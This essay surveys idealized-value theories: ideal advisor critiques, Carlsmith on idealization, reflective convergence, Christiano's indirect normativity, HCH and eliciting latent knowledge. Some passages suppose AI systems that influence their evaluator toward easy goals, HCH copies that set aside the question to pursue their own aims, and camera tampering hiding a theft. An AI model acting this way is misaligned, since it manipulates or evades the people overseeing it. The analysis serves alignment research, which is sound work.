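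Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare the lives a person could lead, the adviser has to know what each would be like. A written report might not convey this to someone with very different tastes and experiences. If the adviser instead lived the lives one after another, memories of the earlier ones would affect the later ones. For example, someone who remembers being a film star cannot find out what it is like to live contentedly in a remote village and know of no other life. The order of the lives would also matter, and ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

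One could erase the adviser's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. This would preserve each experience, but the adviser would then have many incompatible opinions, each formed by someone with a different outlook. The facts about the lives don't determine how to combine those opinions.

Connie Rosati's 1995 criticism is about the adviser's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. But appreciating some lives from the inside takes traits the person lacks, and acquiring them may change what they care about. The recommendation would then come from an adviser whose concerns the person doesn't share, and the adviser's extra information would not give the person a reason to follow it.

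Beaulieu (1997) answers part of this criticism. Rosati had argued that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, and so can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies that people's ideals for themselves are among their motives, so the theory can include them. Yudkowsky's plan does so explicitly by counting Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred. The reply works well for Fred, whose ideal is clear, but less well for someone torn between ideals, since a different adviser would suit each one.

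Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its jobs can be. The examples above support this. Lonnie already wants to feel better but is wrong about how to do it, and almost any accurate adviser would give him the same advice. Someone choosing between a life in politics and one in a monastery may have made no mistake, and here the adviser's outlook determines the answer.

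### Which improvements count?

Joe Carlsmith's essay "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) raises the problem of how to choose the right way to idealize a person. The problem would not arise for a robot whose goal of making paperclips was written in one part of its program, because its designers could make it smarter and check that this part stayed the same. People have no such part, and if a person's values are defined as whatever the idealization process produces, the person has nothing to compare the output with to tell whether the process corrupted those values.

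Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. Altruists who haven't read it may call it brainwashing, while those who have think it opened their eyes. A rule that gives the thinker all available information would seem to require the thinker to read it. Carlsmith also imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and can't explain why that would be better than a world of happy puppies. In Yudkowsky's terms, this wish is at a long distance from Carlsmith's present self.

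Giving the thinker full information doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between their desires. We could let people's present attitudes decide, but those may conflict too, and it is unclear why people's opinions about methods of reflection should overrule attachments such as those to their families. Letting the idealized self decide is circular, because a process that brainwashed someone into maximizing paperclips could also make them endorse the brainwashing.

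Yudkowsky had noticed this circle. He wrote that although you can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to that wiser self, and so on. This gives the process a definite place to start. But the first round has to supply knowledge in some way and in some order, and any effect this has on the first answer can carry into every later round.

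Carlsmith largely tolerates the uncertainty. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but few of them would spend their lives eating bricks or filling the universe with helium. He can treat them as advisers and decide for himself how much to trust each one. But an AI acting for billions of people needs a rule for combining the advice.

In "Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested that different idealized selves could negotiate like members of a parliament. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky's proposal is a method for finding out what to do, whereas ideal advisor theorists were trying to define what is good. A method can be useful without being exactly right. If 98 of 100 idealized selves oppose a policy, the AI has good reason not to adopt it, and if they split 55 to 45, the AI can leave the question to the living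 person.

Looking for agreement among the possible advisers is the best reply to Velleman and Sobel, whose arguments show that there may be no single ideal adviser but not that the possible advisers disagree about everything. This approach works better for ruling things out than for choosing a detailed future. Someone also has to decide which possible selves sit in the parliament. If half of them have read Carlsmith's novel, the vote on altruism may be close, and if nearly all of them have read it, egoism may win easily.

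### Would reflection bring people together?

A parliament has an easier task if its members mostly agree, and Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect people to agree more after reflection. Better knowledge would correct the factual mistakes behind some disputes, and more thought would improve the poor reasoning behind others. He also observed that rival groups' hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. But he accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should not force an answer.

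The philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more doubtful. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), part of their "Better Futures" series, they ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so broad agreement on peace and prosperity would not be enough.

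They compare reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot are still close together after 10 meters, whatever directions they chose. If their directions differ by just five degrees, they will be less than a meter apart at that point but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, which may be the only reason they agree now.

Much of that agreement is also about goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases. With much more advanced technology, the one who values pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the other would consider that a loss.

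The comparison with walking assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Two walkers heading down into the same valley could set off in different directions and still meet at the bottom. So the dispute is partly about whether anything in ethics draws people together in this way. *Moral realists* believe there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, which might draw reflective people toward the same beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the correct view could seem so alien that people would refuse to act on it, or would avoid learning it.

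If there are no such facts, they see little reason for people to reach the same views. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet, and use the same method of reflection. One might give more weight to simple principles and the other to intuitions about cases, and they might differ on how far reflection may take them from their original views. Forethought calls these choices "free parameters".

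MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that shared human preferences are too imprecise to pick out one of an enormous number of possible futures. This argument is strongest against the idea that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. It is a problem for Yudkowsky's plan to the extent that the plan requires a detailed future. The problem is smaller if the AI provides only what he calls emergency first aid, because people can agree on preventing a catastrophe without agreeing on what would be best.

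MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that even people who expect no convergence act mainly on the possibility that many different beings would converge, rather than seek power for themselves. If nobody converges, someone with a billionth of all power who multiplies it by 100 might raise the value of the future by about one part in a million of what it could be. If beings of many kinds do converge, and surviving gives us a 10% chance of a great future, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would achieve as much, and that seems easier.

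A commenter on Carlsmith's essay questioned a similar argument for trusting reflection. The argument is that if different methods of reflection converge, people who refuse to reflect will miss the answer, and if the methods don't converge, it doesn't matter which answer people reach. The commenter objected that this holds only for people whose values are still unsettled, because those who already care deeply about something may lose it by following a method that happens to lead elsewhere. A participant in an online discussion of the "Better Futures" series described a related split between people who think a great future must have recognizably human values and people who think it must be radically different.

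In a post introducing the essay, Will MacAskill says a near-best future is very unlikely by default and will require people to work hard to find out what is morally best. Partial convergence might be enough if groups can trade. For example, one group could shape the Milky Way as it likes and leave the other reachable galaxies to a group with more ambitious aims. Trade works less well when both groups want as much of the same resources as possible, and either group could also use threats to extract concessions.

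MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to reflect with the help of superintelligent AI advisers, which could differ in training and personality. Two people who start with nearly the same values might then end up with very different ones because they chose different advisers. An AI following Yudkowsky's plan could check for this before acting by extrapolating the same person several times, each time with a different adviser. If the results differed widely, which Yudkowsky would call a large spread, the AI should leave the question open.

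## Christiano's considered judgment: a person with an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky's proposal barely specifies what tools the imagined Fred would have for thinking. Paul Christiano's definitions of idealized reflection give the thinker particular tools. In their general form, as in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the value of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity* because it describes a way to find out what is good instead of stating it directly.

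### A simulated person at a terminal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) worked out one version precisely. As far as he knew, it was the first precise description of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

The description combines a model of one person's brain with an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. The brain model could be the simplest program that fits recorded data about how the person responds to what they see and hear. The simulated person works at the computer for as long as they like and then outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The person can use the computer to work out what the AI does, then output a high number if they approve and a low one if they don't.

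The AI only has to make good guesses about the output of this process, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critique of the proposal, compares the proposal to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and hard to compute. People can make such guesses too. For instance, we can be fairly confident that the process would output a low number if the AI tortured people.

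One commenter doubted that an AI could make such guesses from the definition alone. If its designers gave it only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a kind of scrambled code, the unlimited computer could still recover the data by trying every possibility, so the number would be the same. But the AI could no longer infer from the definition that torture would lower the number. Christiano hoped that an AI would also learn about the person's likely output by watching people or asking them.

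The person can run any program but is cut off from the world, so the definition allows unlimited computation and almost no new evidence. Christiano expected them to start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. The community might consist of copies of themselves, models of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. A commenter replied that a moral person would refuse to search through simulated worlds, since some would contain terrible suffering.

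The person could accidentally start a computation that never finishes, which would hang the terminal and prevent them from ever outputting a number. No program can always tell which computations will never finish. The designers could have the computer stop anything that runs for more than a million years, but Christiano wanted the person to be able to run computations of any length.

### How the room could change the thinker

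Christiano conceded that the situation meant to reveal the person's values could change them, as with the shy chameleon. Anyone who found an apparently unlimited computer would soon realize that they were in a hypothetical situation. He said that this discovery would change his own views about the moral importance of people in hypothetical situations. Most people never need an opinion on that, but here it could determine the answer. If the simulated people decide that they matter as much as everyone outside, or if they are selfish, they may direct the AI to serve their own interests.

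A commenter also objected that early choices could compound, because the person has to build their surroundings from scratch and each decision affects who makes the next one. If they consult their first companion about whom to create second, and both of them about the third, the first choice will have influenced the other 99 by the time there are 100 companions. The commenter also thought the person might begin with an attractive companion and then put off the work indefinitely.

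The designers' choices matter too. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether the simulated person should be able to feel hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but being able to suffer from it may be part of what makes people care about others. The designers must also choose whose brain to use. The critique concludes that the proposal hides decisions about values inside decisions about implementation.

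One of the programs the person could run is the AI itself. The AI's success depends on the number they output, so a commenter worried that it might influence them to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Another replied that the simulated researchers should not listen to the AI until they understood how to do so safely. That rule is sensible, but the definition does not impose it, so the person has to recognize the danger and avoid a tool that is available from the first day.

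### A few days and an oracle

In a later proposal, the person spends only a few days on each question. They can reason, write programs, run experiments, talk to friends, and put any other question to an oracle, J, which answers at once. R[J] stands for the answers the person gives with J's help. These should be at least as good as J's own answers, since the person can check those and consult J as often as they like. If the two sets of answers are the same, further reflection of this kind changes nothing, and J is the person's *considered judgment*.

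Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from the start of a chess game. White has 20 possible first moves, so the person asks J about the 20 resulting positions and answers "yes" if White can force a win from at least one. When it is Black's turn, the person answers "yes" only if White can still force a win after every possible reply by Black. If the game is already over, the person answers without J.

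If J is right about every position in which the game must end within 10 moves, the person will be right about every position in which it must end within 11. J gives the same answers as the person, so J is right about those positions too. The same reasoning applies to 12 moves, 13 moves and so on. The rules end a game after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so every game is finite and J is right about every position. The person has perhaps worked for an hour, but their answer takes account of every line of play.

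The same method works for other large searches. To find the best of a million designs, the person asks J for the best of the first half million and the best of the rest, and compares the two. J's answers come from the same procedure, so 20 rounds of comparison cover all the designs. To find the result of a long computation, the person carries out one step and asks J for the result of the rest. Christiano limits each question and answer to a one-gigabyte file, but a computation that fits in a gigabyte can run for up to about 2^(8 billion) steps before it repeats itself.

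Calculators and SAT solvers are therefore allowed but nearly redundant, because J already supplies what they would compute. The person is close to logically omniscient on the questions these tools can answer. Tools still make a difference if they supply evidence, as experiments do, or if they might affect the person's judgment, as friends might.

### Answers that confirm themselves

The chess argument works because every question leads to questions about positions nearer the end of the game. But some questions lead back to themselves. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B forever. To find the result from A, the person asks J about B, and to find the result from B, they ask J about A. If J answers "7" both times, so does the person, and J equals R[J]. The same is true if J answers "8", although the program never produces a result.

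At least one considered judgment always exists if J may answer at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that J answers "yes" to some question, and r(p) the probability that the person then answers "yes". Someone who always says the opposite of J has r(p) = 1 − p, so neither a certain "yes" nor a certain "no" is consistent, but p = 0.5 is. Christiano uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a consistent set of probabilities exists for all the questions together.

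Some questions have no right answer that a computer could check, such as whether to adopt a certain moral principle. A person with no opinion on such a question might ask J three times and go with the majority. If J says "yes" with probability p, independently each time, the person says "yes" with probability r(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This equals p when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. If J says "yes" 60% of the time, the person does so 64.8% of the time, and a second person who consults the first in the same way does so about 71.6% of the time. With further rounds the figure approaches 100%, or zero if J says "yes" 40% of the time.

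"Yes" and "no" are both self-confirming here, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. If the person would have been evenly split without J, both answers are 0.5 away from the unaided endpoint U.

Independent thought reduces the problem. If the person ignores J a tenth of the time and is then equally likely to say "yes" or "no", the two lopsided answers move to about 94% and 6%. If they ignore J at least a third of the time, 50/50 is the only consistent answer. So the number of answers the definition allows can depend on how much the person relies on the oracle, which the definition leaves up to them.

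### The four-year-old and the virus

Christiano thought a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that the child would play terrible chess even with an oracle. He worried that adults might be in the same position on harder questions. But he thought there was a good chance they were not, because an adult knows to ask how to approach a question and has time to use the answer. Even if he was wrong, he expected an adult's considered judgment to be much wiser than the adult.

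He also imagined an answer, V, that works like a virus: anyone who reads V responds with V to whatever question they are considering. An oracle that always returned V would satisfy J = R[J]. He thought this extreme case unlikely, since people can answer some questions directly and would not answer those with a complicated virus. But harmful answers could still spread through a network of related questions, especially when the questions form circles or the person searches through every possibility.

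The search for the best design shows how this could happen. In each round, the person reads two files and keeps the one they find better. If one of the million files is worthless but persuades every reader that it is the best, it will win all 20 rounds. A search over a few hundred honest designs would probably not have included such a file. The person creates this danger by searching so widely, even though no one is trying to deceive them.

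Christiano's remedy is to scrutinize the reasoning in great detail. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where error correction works only if it removes more errors than it introduces. If three checkers independently make a mistake 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of three such majorities is wrong about 0.2% of the time. But if each checker is wrong more than half the time, taking majorities makes errors more common. The checkers' mistakes must also be independent, but a persuasive file might fool them all. If scrutiny could not catch such failures, Christiano would want to allow only questions that never form circles. That would rule out the self-confirming answers, but the persuasive file would still win its comparisons.

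Christiano did not expect considered judgment to include every fact. The person cannot say exactly how much Mars weighs unless they have enough evidence or can collect it within a few days. He treated sufficiently complex computations as another kind of empirical fact. J can follow enormous computations one step at a time, but some need more memory than fits in a one-gigabyte question.

Christiano was not sure that this was a drawback. If a machine consults its user's considered judgment about what to do, that judgment can be to run an experiment. Including the result in the definition would not help, because the machine would still have to run the experiment before it could act on the result.

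To approximate J, Christiano imagined a machine that predicts the person's answers very accurately. It would answer 99% of questions by prediction alone and pass the other 1% to the person to work through, so that it kept learning. If the practice questions were random files, nearly all would be meaningless, and a machine could do well on average while getting every sensible question wrong. He therefore had the machine draw its practice questions from those it predicted would come up while answering others. Real users would then train the machine on the questions they cared about.

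### Hugh consults Hugh

In 2016 Christiano named a simpler version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

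Hugh has to answer the questions he can and split the others into smaller ones, because if he passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives an example with workers who have 15 minutes each. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 can ask others for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019. They reply with 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and the first worker adds these up to get 1,761,669.

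In this basic version, a copy disappears once it has answered. *Strong HCH* lets Hugh ask the same copy follow-up questions. He can also pass on a pointer to a copy or a long document, so a later copy can use a document that Hugh has never read in full. One critic thought this made Hugh's role unclear, because if the machine is already more capable than he is, he could just keep questioning the same copy and let it do the thinking.

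In the basic version of HCH, Hugh consults only copies of himself, so no adviser with different aims takes part, but the copies cannot tell him a fact about the world that he doesn't know. Ought considers adding outside tools such as web searches and programming notebooks. A search is easy to add if the information changes slowly, because every copy gets the same result. A conversation with a real user is harder to add, because each message changes the situation and thousands of copies talking to one user would interfere with each other. They would need to take turns or send their messages through a single channel.

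Replacing outside advisers with copies does not guarantee cooperation. Joe Collman, who studies AI alignment, has argued that a judge who cares about the world may reward an AI for giving the most valuable information it has, whatever the question was. The same could apply to HCH. If Hugh is an altruist and a copy's answer might reach the real world, the copy could ignore a question about chess and choose its own subject, such as a treatment for cancer, on which its answer might be true and useful.

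### "The same answer, but faster"

One reader objected that HCH would give only the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, "but faster". This is right for 351 × 5,019, because Hugh could do the whole multiplication himself and loses nothing by writing down the parts.

For larger questions, the amount of thought makes a difference. In one discussion of HCH, participants imagined a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can consult ten people on the next level. That adds up to 1,111,111,111 days of thought, or about three million years. If U is what Hugh would conclude within his own lifetime, the tree can reach conclusions far beyond U. One participant guessed that the tree could start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if it could use pointers. Another replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

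The objection could still hold for an imaginary Hugh who lived for three million years. But he would remember what he had learned, while every copy in the tree starts as Hugh was on the first morning. Starting fresh protects the tree from long isolation, which might change what Hugh cares about. It also prevents any copy from becoming an expert, so all the expertise has to be in the questions and answers the copies write.

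Some knowledge is easy to write down. A mathematician can ask for proofs of three lemmas and combine them without knowing how anyone found them. But judging whether a novel's ending works depends on an impression the reader forms over 400 pages, and if 400 copies of the reader each read one page and wrote a summary, none of them would have that impression. Ought describes a similar problem when one worker pauses for an answer and another takes over from the notes. Anything the first worker had in mind but did not write down is lost, and follow-up questions help only if someone knows what to ask.

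Researchers have disagreed about whether HCH was supposed to match a person who thinks for a long time. One saw no reason to expect such a match. Another replied that the argument for safety needs only the weaker claim that a large team of non-expert copies could together be as capable as an expert. HCH could then be useful without preserving U, but we would need some other argument that its answers reflect Hugh's values.

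Yudkowsky doubts that there is one. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he uses John Searle's thought experiment about a person who replies in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. The whole room might understand Chinese, but the person inside could not use it to order the food they like. Similarly, a tree of copies might understand something no single copy does, and act on it in ways none of them would choose. Christiano replied that he was not arguing that a system made of aligned parts must itself be aligned.

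Yudkowsky's objection is weakest when someone can check the whole by checking its parts, as with the multiplication, and much stronger when the copies follow a program too complicated for any of them to understand. Each copy might then carry out its step correctly and have no reason to object, while the program worked toward a goal that Hugh would reject.

### The 2021 revision: trusting tomorrow's self

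Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replaced the simulated person at a terminal with a chain of people in the real world. Their main subject is how to get an AI to report what it knows. In their example, an AI guards a diamond and can predict what a camera will show, but a thief could tamper with the camera. The AI should report whether the diamond is really there, rather than what a person watching the video would believe. In a June 2026 paper, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens used diagrams of cause and influence to define this problem formally. They describe it as training an AI to report its beliefs honestly.

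If the problem were solved, a person could ask the AI what would happen to them over the next 24 hours under each of its possible plans. If one plan would leave them hungry and another would leave them fed, they would probably rather hand their decisions to the future self who had eaten. That future self would choose whom to trust next, and so on through a long chain. The last person in the chain would judge the AI's present options. The AI predicts the later choices, so nobody has to live through them first. Where it cannot predict them in detail, it can keep people safe and acquire resources for them to use once they have decided what they want.

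Christiano later gave a reader two reasons for the change. His main concern was that an AI might be good at acquiring power without being able to reason about his abstract 2012 definition. The new version requires predictions about ordinary people and the future, which such an AI would already need to make. The other reason was that the simulated person lived in conditions so unlike real life that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. Ideally, the people in the new chain would be indistinguishable from real people, so none of them would discover that they were hypothetical. The new version also avoids relying on mathematical facts too complex for people to derive, whereas the simulated person in the 2012 version could compute anything.

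This approach does not need a list of permitted tools. Christiano and colleagues point out that our future selves can build all sorts of tools, including other kinds of AI, and can change over many generations. A person can even hand their decisions to a machine. They also suggest that two AI systems could debate which future self to trust, so aids may influence who is chosen as the delegate as well as what the delegate thinks.

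This improves on letting the final thinker approve the aids that shaped them, because each person judges the next day's changes before undergoing them. But small errors can accumulate. If each daily handover had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong unnoticed, the chance of at least one such error in ten years would be about 97%. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people who live without AI also rely on each day's self to choose well for the next.

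The people in the chain may also have reasons to hide mistakes. Someone might realize that the AI made a bad decision years earlier, but reporting it could lead the AI to choose a different plan under which that person would never exist. Christiano admitted that he did not know how to handle this and that the strongest form of the proposal probably could not work.

### When the unusual conclusion is the right one

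A person comparing two versions of tomorrow may not notice that someone has manipulated one of them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement that looks harmless but leads its viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer can look back over those years without finding anything wrong.

Their solution is to consider all the advertisements the person might have watched instead. If 1,000 of them look equally good in advance and only one leads to an obsession with paperclips, the AI should not treat that obsession as the person's considered opinion. This resembles Dai's idea of comparing spreads of outcomes. The solution does not require anyone to understand how the advertisement works, but the AI has to predict what would have happened if the person had watched the others, which may be a separate unsolved problem.

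An unusual result is not always a sign of manipulation. Suppose that most possible mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad without their noticing. Averaging over all the mixtures would then favor the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would allow an exception for the conditions most like those people have lived in before, so the AI would give more weight to the conclusions of people breathing normal air.

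That exception helps less with new tools, because familiar conditions don't show which ones are reliable. Most possible books about relativity would contain serious errors. If readers couldn't tell in advance which books were correct, one who happened to pick a correct book would reach an unusual conclusion, and the AI might discount it just as it discounts the paperclip maker's. Readers can avoid this by preferring books that experts have checked, so that the average covers mostly accurate books. But they have to know which experts to trust before they start reading.
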